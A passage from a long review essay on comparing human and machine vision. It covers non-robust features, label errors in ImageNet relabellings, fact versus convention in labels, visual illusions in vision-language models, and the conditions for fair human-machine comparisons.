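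Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, which would make them look more like lens flare than plumage. But the test was somewhat biased against these features, because they came from networks trained with labels. Methods that learn without labels may rely on different non-robust features. The original features had also already passed a weaker test, since networks of different designs could learn them. Nearly all the methods use neural networks and the same photographs, so deciding which ones count as independent is a matter of judgement.

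### Patterns in medical scans

A real but invisible signal would be most valuable in medicine, because the ground truth can come from a biopsy or the later course of a disease. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images, including X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound images and microscope slides of tissue. They used balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight.

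Networks trained only on the seemingly mislabelled images scored 59.2% on normal tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays of possible pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The team also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both on normal images and on images damaged by noise, blur, compression and similar changes.

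| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, normal | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, damaged | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, normal | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Ignoring non-robust features lowered performance by 10 to 12 points on normal images in these two collections and raised it by 21 to 33 points on damaged ones. The pneumonia X-rays were the only collection where adversarial training did not give the best result on damaged images. Mouton and colleagues advise choosing a training method according to how the hospital will use the classifier. If its images will always resemble the training images, the non-robust features are worth keeping.

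The experiment doesn't show whether these features come from the disease or the equipment. A faint change in tissue and a faint trace of a particular scanner could both predict a diagnosis if, say, one hospital treats sicker patients and uses a different machine. Noise and blur would remove either. Data from other hospitals would be a better test, because a sign of disease should still predict the diagnosis there and a trace of one hospital's scanner should not. The researchers say that independently collected data would be a useful next step.

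The experiment also did not show that clinicians could not see the features. No clinicians took part, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, far coarser than a scan on a radiologist's screen. With random targets, some visible features may also have leaked into the altered images.

### Whether people partly see what networks see

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, the psychologists Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether adversarial images mean anything to people. They mostly used images with visible patterns. Many were "fooling images", meaningless designs that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that AlexNet called a bagel. The researchers asked people to guess the machine's answer. Given the machine's label and a random alternative, people chose the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. In another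 experiment, people saw 48 labels and were asked what each picture was, rather than what the machine had called it. By the researchers' count, 90% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between what something looks like and what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier must pick a label from its list and cannot express this difference, so "bagel" may be a reasonable choice.

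Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. The 90% figure included every participant who matched the machine on at least two of 48 pictures, and half of those who matched it on one. By that method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the machine on only 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing, and nobody matched it on as many as half.

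New experiments by the same team suggest that people were making educated guesses. One picture contained a bright orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano. When the alternative labels were random, people chose the network's label for such pictures 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared an obvious feature with the picture, as "table lamp" and "lighter" do with the orange curve, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. The network's 1,000 labels included those alternatives, and it still chose "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. For images resembling television static, people agreed with the network about as often as expected by chance.

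The two teams agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. People can find some resemblance in some of these pictures, but it rarely leads them to the network's answer unless the list of options helps. The 10% figure rules out pure guessing, but people are still far from recognising what the network detects.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested people on photographs with small changes in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They made adversarial examples that transferred strongly between networks, and they imitated the first stages of human vision to do so. People who saw the pictures for about 70 milliseconds became slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if the change pushed networks towards "dog". Dujmović and colleagues note that human accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks misclassified the same pictures with high confidence.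 The result shows that people are not completely immune when they have almost no time to look, but not that they use the features Ilyas and colleagues found, because the researchers had tailored these changes to human vision.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they think the reason may be the limits of human eyesight. Some changes are too faint to alter a single pixel on a monitor, so missing them reveals little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues answer that networks also fail after changes that everyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose. This is good evidence that eyesight cannot explain all the differences between people and networks. Eyesight may still be the main obstacle for the faintest patterns, and none of these experiments tested whether people could learn to use such patterns if a display made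 them visible.

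## Errors and disagreement in human judgements

Limited eyesight is only one reason people's answers can be a poor standard. People also mislabel things they can see clearly and disagree about what a word such as "gun" covers. Both problems affect ImageNet, whose labels are based on quick votes by paid workers.

### Relabelling 50,000 photographs

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all of ImageNet's validation images. Seven annotators trained by the team worked through the categories in related groups, such as terriers. For each category, they first studied the images and wrote a working definition. They then used suggestions from models to help draw a box around every object on ImageNet's list that a viewer would notice straight away.

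About 12% of the original labels are wrong according to the new labels, including those for the 3.8% of images that contain no object from the list. Several labels are valid for 33.3% of all images. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained network EVA-02 and the language model GPT-5.4, measured against the new labels.

| Valid labels | Original label | Share of images | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
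|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | right | 57.4% | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| One | wrong | 5.5% | 35.6% | 46.1% |
| Several | one of them | 30.6% | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| Several | none of them | 2.8% | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| None | wrong | 3.8% | not scored | not scored |

The new labels raised the scores of networks trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percentage points, and those of multimodal language models by 5 to 6 points. Part of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any of several valid labels. But the ImageNet-trained networks also seem to have had an unfair advantage under the old labels. A classifier that never made a mistake could match the original label on at most 91.4% of the images that contain a listed object, because the other 8.6% have a wrong label. EVA-02 matched 91.3% even though it does make mistakes, so some of its score must have come from repeating wrong labels. The published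 figures imply that it repeated the wrong label on about a third or more of the wrongly labelled images. It may have learned these errors from training images labelled in the same way, or it may confuse the same objects that the workers did.

### Errors in the corrections

Careful relabelling does not remove all the errors. At an earlier stage of their project, Kisel and colleagues had their annotators re-examine images for which the annotators had rejected the original label and GPT-4o's answer differed from the replacement. The annotators saw four suggestions in random order, without being told the source of each: the original label, their team's own label, and the answers of GPT-4o and another model. They accepted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in 52.6% of the single-label cases and 49.5% of the multi-label cases. In the single-label cases, they judged their team's first label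 completely wrong about half the time.

These images were unusually difficult, so the annotators' overall error rate was surely much lower. Seeing the model's answer may also have swayed them, though they rejected it in many other cases. The researchers conclude that people and models label better together than either does alone.

Independent relabellings also differ from each other. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with ReaL, a 2020 relabelling in which people accepted or rejected labels proposed by models. After setting aside uncertain cases, Guo found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of the images. Chance alone would produce about 77% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.4.

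### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Researchers often build difficult tests by keeping the images that existing classifiers get wrong. This method also collects label errors, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Guo measured the effect with 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet. All of them were marked wrong on 1,892 validation images, and 61% of those with a clear new annotation had a wrong original label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object, which are what the builders of a difficult test want.

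Classifiers rarely all fail on a correctly labelled image. Guo's figures imply that all 66 classifiers failed together on fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images, compared with about a fifth of the wrongly labelled ones.

Some published tests contain many labelling errors. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a version of CLIP could not classify however the researchers cropped them. About half of it comes from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A, which the AligNet researchers used, has a lower error rate. One person labelled a sample without seeing any model's answers and found errors in 10% of the images for which a correct label could be decided, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-A's builders had asked people to pick out clear pictures from those the classifiers got wrong, which probably helped.

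Wrong labels can also distort comparisons between people and machines. A person and a classifier that never made mistakes would both be marked wrong on exactly the mislabelled images, so their error consistency would be 1.

### Facts and conventions

One of the corrected photographs shows a snake half buried in sand. ImageNet's label was "Saharan horned viper", but the snake was a sidewinder, an American species that evolved a very similar appearance. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Even if a thousand people had called the snake a horned viper, they would all have been wrong, because human judgement here is evidence about a fact, and better evidence can overrule it.

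Someone could know who made a toy gun, what it is made of and that it cannot fire, and still not know whether to label it "gun". That depends on how people use the word, or on a rule the dataset's makers adopt. Volkov and colleagues labelled such objects as the thing they imitate and also marked them as imitations. Another team could exclude toys without making a mistake about any object.

We can tell the two situations apart by asking whether people would still disagree if they knew everything about the object. People arguing about the snake would stop once they learned where the photo was taken, but people arguing about the toy might continue even if they knew all the facts.

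When a classifier contradicts most people, it matters whether the question is about fact or usage. If it is about fact, the classifier may have detected something they missed, such as a sign of disease that clinicians cannot see. If it is about usage, such as what counts as a "gun", a classifier that departs from the agreed use is wrong for anyone who relies on that use. One person can still get the agreed use wrong, for example by misreading the instructions, so a single person's answer is evidence of that use but does not settle it.

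### Cases that mix the two

Many labels combine a fact with a convention. ImageNet has four categories from the weasel family: weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret. An expert who relabelled them found that more than half of the pictures labelled "weasel" were mislabelled, many because they showed minks or ferrets. Which animal a picture shows is a fact. But in American English, "weasel" often covers the whole family, and by that usage the labels on the mink and ferret pictures are correct. The narrower meaning makes more sense in a list with separate categories for the relatives, but it is still a convention.

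Nearly all of the pictures in the "black-footed ferret" category are of domestic ferrets, so nearly all of its labels were false. The researchers renamed the category "domestic ferret", which made most of the labels true without changing any pictures.

In other cases, the correct label depends on a fact that could be checked in principle but isn't visible in the picture. Two photographs show white cream on someone's skin. The annotators labelled one "sunscreen" because the person was on a beach, and took the other for body paint because the background looked like a festival. They couldn't check the contents of the tube, which would have settled the matter.

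A labelling convention can also fail for one category while working for others. Excluding models and drawings may be sensible for guns, but it would leave the "triceratops" category with no images, because there are no living ones to photograph.

The estimate that 33.3% of images have several valid labels depends partly on which objects count. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, including car wheels a few dozen pixels wide. They later limited the task to objects that people notice immediately, because the results depended on how hard each annotator looked. Earlier relabellings of the same images had found several labels on only 11% to 22% of them, so much of the difference must come from what annotators looked for and counted.

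### Categories that monkeys can and cannot learn

Monkeys see much as people do but have no human language or culture, so they might help show which categories depend on convention. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary in *eLife* (Wang, 2026), describes an experiment by Han Zhang, Gouki Okazawa and colleagues. Three monkeys sorted pictures into two groups in more than ten tasks, over about 315,000 trials. They received feedback on some pictures and then had to sort new ones.

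The monkeys learned common categories in two or three days. They could then tell animate from inanimate things in new pictures, including types of object that they had not seen in training. They could also tell indoor from outdoor scenes in new pictures, and objects that are large in real life from those that are small. They failed to generalise the difference between Eastern and Western cultural objects, although people did this well. When the researchers divided pictures into two arbitrary groups, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly.

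Wang suggests that the gap may mark where vision ends and cultural knowledge begins. This is plausible, but that boundary differs from the one between fact and convention. Whether a teapot comes from China or England is largely a fact about its history, even though a monkey cannot know it. The line between "large" and "small" is a convention, yet the monkeys learned it because size correlates with visible features. Their results therefore show which categories an animal can learn from pictures and feedback, but not who decides the right answer.

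An earlier experiment also suggests that culture does not always give people an advantage. In *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques*, people sorted four categories of photographs better than monkeys did, but neither species was consistently better at sorting four categories of paintings.

Across all the tasks in the 2026 experiment, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while people were closer to networks trained to match images with language. If part of the human standard comes from language, a classifier may need language, or labels that carry the same information, to meet it.

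### Whose judgement counts

Volkov and colleagues claim that, for closely related categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten labels from a crowd, citing a 2015 study of bird photographs. Combining many opinions usually reduces error, but only if people's mistakes are independent and most people are more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose that 11 people each choose between two species of snake. If each has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right 92% of the time. If the snake looks more like the wrong species, so that each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 25% of the time, and adding more people would lower that figure.

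How accurate a model appears depends on who labels the images. On 159 pictures from the weasel family, GPT-4o matched 64% of the original crowd labels, while EVA-02 matched 74%. Against the expert's labels, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, with 84% to EVA-02's 81%. Experts can also make mistakes, and Volkov and colleagues note that even specialists find some species very hard to tell apart in photographs.

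Experts are less helpful when people disagree about what a word means, because the right label depends on how the people using it understand the word. To some English speakers, "polecat" means a European relative of the ferret, and to others it means a skunk. A classifier for British gamekeepers and one for American hikers could reasonably label the same picture differently.

The annotators for ReImageNet came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia. Some of ImageNet's categories were outside their experience, such as "abaya", a loose robe that many Muslim women wear. They studied these categories online, but the researchers accept that the annotators may have missed cultural nuances. Comparing the annotators' work would not reveal a misunderstanding they all shared, though annotators who wear abayas might notice a mistake about abayas.

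Judgements may also vary with age. Young children showed a somewhat lower shape bias than the participants in the original texture experiment, although the figures come from different studies. Adult usage is normally the better guide to what a word conventionally means, because young children are still learning how adults use words. But a picture search designed for children might work better if it matched how children use words.

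### Recording the spread of answers

A single label does not record this disagreement. One alternative is a soft label, which gives each category the share of people who chose it. VisAlign used soft labels for its uncertain pictures. If 30 out of 50 people call a blurred animal a cat and 20 call it a dog, the soft label is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", whereas the usual hard label would be 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog".

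Soft labels change what a network learns to do. Training commonly minimises a quantity called cross-entropy:

loss = −(sum of *p* × ln *q* over all categories),

where *p* is the label's value for a category and *q* is the network's probability for it. The table compares a cautious network with a confident one on the blurred animal.

| Network's probabilities | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label |
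|---|---|---|
| cat 0.60, dog 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| cat 0.99, dog 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

A lower loss is better. With a hard label, the loss is lowest when the network assigns all its probability to that label, while with a soft label it is lowest when the network's probabilities match the split in people's answers.

CIFAR-10H, a small dataset introduced by Joshua Peterson and colleagues in 2019, records how people label the images in the CIFAR-10 test set. According to Guo, it has about 50 human votes for each image, and the most common vote differs from the official label for 0.8% of the images. Peterson and colleagues argued in their paper's title that human uncertainty makes classification more robust. Fifty votes give only a rough estimate of how a wider population would vote. If 60% of them are for "cat", the share in that population could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

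A soft label also does not show why people disagreed. A split of 60 to 40 could mean that the picture is too blurred for anyone to be sure, or that everyone sees a toy gun clearly but 40% do not call it a gun. A clearer photograph would end the disagreement in the first case but not in the second.

For factual questions, the share of people who choose an answer can differ from the probability that it is right. Suppose 50 people all think a blurred animal is 60% likely to be a cat. If they have to choose one answer, all 50 will say "cat", and the soft label will give "cat" a probability of 100%. The same would happen if all 50 mistook the sidewinder for a horned viper. Asking people how confident they are would reveal their doubt about the cat, but it wouldn't correct their mistake about the snake.

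### Whether a model should copy illusions

When a visual illusion leads most people to the same wrong answer, a model cannot both agree with them and be correct. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used a picture with a short sloping line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. If the line were extended, it would hit the top dot, but only 6 of 131 people said so, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. Five multimodal language models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also chose dots that were too low and were correct in only 2 of 299 trials.

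This is weaker evidence of a shared illusion than it appears, because the correct dot was at the top, so every possible mistake was in the same direction. On the researchers' scale from 0 (correct) to 10, people averaged 4.15 and the models between 4.91 and 7.78. Random guessing would average 5, and three of the models were within 0.2 of that. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future tests put the correct dot in the middle.

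The researchers also looked inside one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A simple linear formula could locate the correct dot from the output of the model's image-processing part with an average error of 0.6 dots, whereas the model's answers were wrong by four to six dots. The model therefore had the information but did not use it. Telling it that the picture was an illusion, or asking it to ignore prior knowledge, did not help. The researchers suspect that models absorb human biases from human descriptions of images, and they warn that these biases could affect measurements in medicine and manufacturing.

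A model shown a famous illusion may simply recall what people usually say about it. Sun and colleagues designed a test for this in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) by altering classic illusions in controlled ways. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) reports that models kept their original answer even when the altered picture contained a real difference in size.

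Whether a model should give the illusory answer depends on the question. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from two Claude models, each with extended reasoning on and off. For the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, the factual question was which line is actually longer, and the appearance question was which one *looks* longer. Averaged over all 25 illusions, the models gave the illusory answer to the factual questions between 0.4% and 13% of the time, depending on the model and setting. When told the correct answer and then asked about appearance, they gave the illusory answer 71% to 89% of the time.

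Whether a model should reproduce human errors about a visual illusion depends on what the model is for. When an illusion makes people misjudge the length of a line, their answers are poor evidence of its length, which a ruler can measure, but they do establish how the line looks to people. A model that helps a designer choose a layout should therefore be able to predict the illusion, while one that measures machine parts should report the actual length.

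The models' answers about appearance may still have come partly from memory. For five of the illusions, they gave the illusory answer just as readily when Watanabe had removed or changed the features that cause the effect. But for 16 of the 25, the best-performing setting did respond to those features. The experiment included no human participants, so it cannot show how closely the models match people on these drawings.

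Some researchers think that illusions reflect something useful about perception. After people watch a pattern drift to the right for a while, a stationary object appears slightly too far to the left. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, found this shift in people's reports and a similar one in the activity of monkeys' brains. The artificial networks they tested, including two that process video, showed almost none. The researchers suggest that the shift may reflect how brains keep perception stable in a changing world, and they recommend training networks to reproduce such effects. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) likewise presents the result as a guide to building AI that works safely alongside people. However, the shift is still an error about where the object is,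 and the experiment did not test whether a network that reproduced it would be better at anything else.

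## Whether the experiments test people and machines on equal terms

Even when the human answers are reliable, a comparison can mislead if the test handicaps one side. In the standard experiment, people see each picture for a fifth of a second, whereas a network receives the exact value of every pixel. A gap in the results could come from a difference in how people and networks recognise objects, or just from the test conditions. Psychologists have long faced the same problem when comparing adults with infants or chimpanzees.

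### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who once says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim".

Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows instead, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar, which made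 it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone wants researchers to take the same care with classifiers, and he first advises giving machines human limits. The eye blurs fine detail, so a network may react to noise that never reaches a person's brain. When Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of their networks, the image changes that still made the networks label a cat as a dog also looked dog-like to people.

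He also suggests giving people limits like those machines have. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025), people saw three images for 800 milliseconds, then had another 1.2 seconds to pick the one that differed most, and received no feedback. The researchers kept the viewing time short to imitate feed-forward networks.

Such limits make a result more convincing when people beat the machine, because they did so despite the handicap, and less convincing when the machine wins, since people might have caught up with a longer look. The time people take to answer is a poor measure of how long they need to see the picture. People typically took one to two seconds per picture when labelling CIFAR-10H, but *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) attributes much of that time to finding the right label on the screen and moving the mouse to it.

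The last advice is to match the task, which can mean giving people and machines different materials. Psychologists who study learning reward rats with water and children with stickers, because the same reward would not motivate both. An experiment on cropped photographs provides an example from vision.

### The smallest recognisable crop

In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped photographs or reduced their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. Recognition dropped suddenly. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise a slightly smaller one, the "recognition gap" is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for computer vision systems tested on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and missing from the models.

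However, the crops marked where people failed, and a machine might fail elsewhere. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the search with a network in place of the people. At each step, their program made several smaller or coarser versions of the picture and kept the one that the network classified best. It stopped when the network's probability for the correct category fell below 0.5 for every new version. On these crops, the network's average gap was 0.99. For a photograph of a pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

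The two gaps measure slightly different things. The human gap is the difference between the shares of people who recognise each crop, while the network's is a difference between one network's probabilities, so a network that tends to give extreme probabilities will have a large gap. The result still undermines the claim that only people show a sudden drop. Another team had found a small human gap on crops selected by a machine, the reverse of Ullman's result. Funke and colleagues point out that, by the original reasoning, this would mean people lack features critical for recognition.

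People and machines still need different parts of the picture to recognise an object. Firestone considers this a relatively minor difference, like a child's preference for stickers over money. That view is reasonable if the question is whether both recognise objects from small, distinctive pieces. The difference matters more to someone who needs a classifier to recognise partly hidden objects whenever people can.

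### A difference that depended on the network

Firestone also describes a difference that he thinks survives a fair test. In 2018, Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre trained nine convolutional networks on simple visual puzzles. The networks could learn whether two shapes were touching, but were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one puzzle that people learn from six examples, the best network still performed at chance after a million. Firestone compares these networks to Nim because poor eyesight could not explain the difference, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and nothing about the shapes obviously favoured people.

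Funke and colleagues got a different result with ResNet-50, a network already trained on ImageNet. It has many more layers of calculation than the 2018 networks, which had at most six, and it needed only 28,000 training images per puzzle. Borowski and Funke report in The Gradient that it scored above 90% on all 23 puzzles, including those about sameness.

Firestone had limited his conclusion to the networks tested and acknowledged that another test might overturn it. He mentions the new result in a footnote, but describes the method as inefficient brute force. When Funke and colleagues used only 1,000 training images, the network did worse on sameness than on puzzles about position. They do not count this as a difference from human vision, because people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the puzzles. A person without that experience might also find sameness harder to learn.

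### Inflated pictures of human ability

Critics often say that networks need far more examples than people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, replies that these critics undercount the examples people get. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images per second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes would get 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, though common sense might count this as one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and Buckner suggests that tens of thousands of examples might be a fairer count. Still, thousands of views of one toy vary less than photographs of thousands of different toys, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

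Buckner calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation". It is the tendency to define an ability in human terms while exaggerating how well people perform. In some studies, for example, children sat in a familiar caregiver's lap, while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. Researchers who assumed that human abilities did not depend on such help could overlook the difference.

Critics of image classifiers make a similar mistake when they compare classifiers with an imaginary person who recognises everything. The students Li and colleagues tested recognised fewer than half of the distorted pictures on average. Firestone adds that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score on Brain-Score, despite having a human brain.

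Buckner is also wary of relying heavily on competence, because people can define a competence in different ways. Two researchers may agree on everything a classifier does and still disagree about whether it "really" recognises cats, because they care about different parts of the ability.

### Whether a different method is a worse one

A machine may also do well by using an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's solution lacks generality whenever it differs substantially from the human one. In their example, a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, but a model that has memorised a huge table of sums cannot, because it fails on sums outside the table.

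They also describe the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. In one study of complicated nested sentences, people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists such unequal preparation as a problem for comparisons.

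Millière and Rathkopf wrote about language models, and only part of their argument applies to vision. Their advice about prompts applies to multimodal language models, whose scores on ImageNet depend heavily on how researchers ask for the answer, but not to ordinary image classifiers, which have no prompt. Their argument about unfamiliar methods applies to both. The grass rule is a bad way to recognise cows because it fails on beaches, not because people would not use it. A classifier that used a detail of a cow's coat that people cannot see, and was right wherever cows appear, would be a good cow classifier.

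The argument doesn't help if the aim is to explain human vision, since a model that works differently then gives the wrong explanation.

### When a good score flatters the machine

An unfair test can also make a network look more human than it is. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether an image contained a closed outline among other lines. It was right 99.95% of the time, and people were right 88% of the time on a similar task. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, whereas people scored 91% with white lines instead of black. This suggests that the network did not solve the problem as people are thought to, by following the line as a whole.

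A second network, which could use only patches 33 pixels wide, still scored close to 90% on the original task. It had apparently learned that a short line with a loose end meant an open outline, because all the distracting lines in the training images were longer. The ResNet-50 did not seem to depend on this clue, since it still did well when the researchers added short distracting lines. The experiment showed that the task could be solved without following the whole outline, but it did not show how the ResNet-50 solved it.

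In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that this kind of mistake affects much of the research on human-like networks. Many studies measure how well a network predicts people's answers or brain activity over a large, mixed set of pictures. They note that a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in entirely different ways. To find out whether two systems share a mechanism, researchers need controlled experiments, which change one property of the picture and compare the results. Brain-Score includes data from the 17 collections of altered pictures used in 2021, but its overall score is an average that hides the differences between them.

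Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, and a network learned to classify the photographs by those patches. The researchers then compared the network with recordings from monkeys' brains by measuring how differently each system responded to every pair of pictures and checking whether the two sets of differences matched. For some positions of the patches, the match was as good as for a network trained on ordinary photographs, even though the monkeys did not rely on the patches.

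The researchers arranged the patches to test whether this could happen, so the experiment does not show how often published scores are misleading. It does support Geirhos and colleagues' point that similar results do not prove a shared strategy.

### Replies to Bowers and colleagues

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree that some claims about networks are exaggerated and that networks still differ from people in important ways. But they call these differences a "snapshot in time" and see no evidence that future networks could not overcome at least some of them. They also object to singling out networks for failing psychological tests that no other model working directly from images can pass. They think understanding vision requires both explanation and prediction, and that an explanation can't be trusted unless it makes predictions.

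Later results only partly support the point about snapshots. The best models that Li and colleagues tested had caught up with people on distorted pictures, but in the 2026 study of more than 200 networks, people still did better on silhouettes.

*Let's move forward* (2023), a reply on behalf of the Brain-Score community, criticises Bowers and colleagues for offering no alternative model. It defends shared public tests and argues that building a separate model for each phenomenon would hold the science back. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) similarly value networks as a general framework that can cover many phenomena. Li and Mur (2023), in *Neural networks need real-world behavior*, support controlled experiments but also want more realistic tasks.

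Bowers and colleagues answered that they had never proposed abandoning networks. They want models that explain experimental results, and they reject the idea that a serious model of vision must accept photographs as input. Shared tests and controlled experiments are compatible, as long as researchers report the results for each change to the pictures separately instead of only as an average.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

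Before a difference counts against the machine, the comparison should meet at least these conditions:

- The viewing time should suit the claim. If people had time for a second look and the network could process the picture only once, the result may show the value of more processing, not a difference in what each can recognise at first sight.
- Both sides should have the same possible answers, comparable instructions and the same number of guesses. Neither should get extra hints, such as the silhouette icons on people's buttons in the cue-conflict test.
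- The researchers should take prior experience into account. A network that has never seen a drawing may fail on drawings because it lacks examples, so its failure does not show that networks of its design cannot learn to recognise them.
- Both sides should be allowed to abstain. If a network has to choose a category for a picture of static, "bottle" may only be its best guess from the list, and a person forced to choose might also give a strange answer.

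## Reasons for and against agreement with people as the goal

Even a comparison that meets all these conditions can apply the wrong standard. Whether it is fair to mark a classifier wrong for contradicting most people depends on what it is for. Such a classifier may be useless for searching a photo album and still help a doctor. Each of the three main arguments for making agreement with people the general goal relies on a premise that fails for some uses.

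### Labels express what users mean

People use a classifier's categories as words, to ask for something or to find something out. Whether a word applies to something in a new picture depends on whether the people who use the word would accept it, and a classifier should give its users what they mean. If these claims are true, a classifier should agree with its users even about pictures unlike its training images.

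Ilievski and colleagues argue similarly that people build models to be useful to people, so researchers assess them relative to human generalisation. A model undergeneralises if its output changes greatly in response to something that should not matter, such as a slight movement of the camera. It overgeneralises if it is confidently wrong because it ignores a difference that does matter, as a classifier that uses the grass rule would be when shown a horse in a pasture. Which differences matter depends on the user. For example, faint noise is irrelevant to a person sorting pictures of animals but not to an engineer looking for faulty cameras.

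The premise about what a word covers is the weakest, because someone who asks for the species of a snake, such as the mislabelled sidewinder, wants the correct species, not most people's first impression. The argument therefore supports agreement with what users mean, but experiments usually measure agreement with what people say when they see a picture.

### Errors that people can foresee

Anyone who relies on a classifier needs to know when to doubt it. If people judge this by which images they find difficult themselves, they will expect errors like their own and be ready to correct them.

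Some evidence suggests that people do judge models this way. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model was less accurate when it made errors on easy tasks than when it made them on hard ones.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, tried to remove the more surprising errors. They called confusing two breeds of dog or two breeds of cat a "human-like" error, and confusing a cat with a dog a "non-human" error. A ResNet-50 identified the right breed in 76.9% of 18,500 pictures and got the species wrong in 1,843. They added two small models that used only the network's probabilities. One predicted whether an answer was wrong, and the other whether the error was non-human. When both predictions were positive, the system switched to the most probable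 breed of the other species. This reduced cat-dog confusions by about 7.7% and raised breed accuracy to 77.6%.

However, people may find it hard to correct an error they can easily foresee. Someone who cannot tell a Siberian husky from a malamute will expect a classifier to confuse the two as well, but she can't tell from the picture whether its answer is right. If it called a cat a dog, she would be surprised but could correct it at a glance. Human-like errors therefore suit a person who checks only the pictures that look difficult. A person who checks every picture may be better off with a classifier whose errors are strange but obvious.

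### Unusual pictures and the designers' intentions

Designers convey much of what they want through labelled examples, which mostly show ordinary things. For unusual pictures, the best available evidence of what the designers want may be how people would label them. A system that labels these pictures differently from people may be following a rule nobody intended, and the results could be serious if it controls something important.

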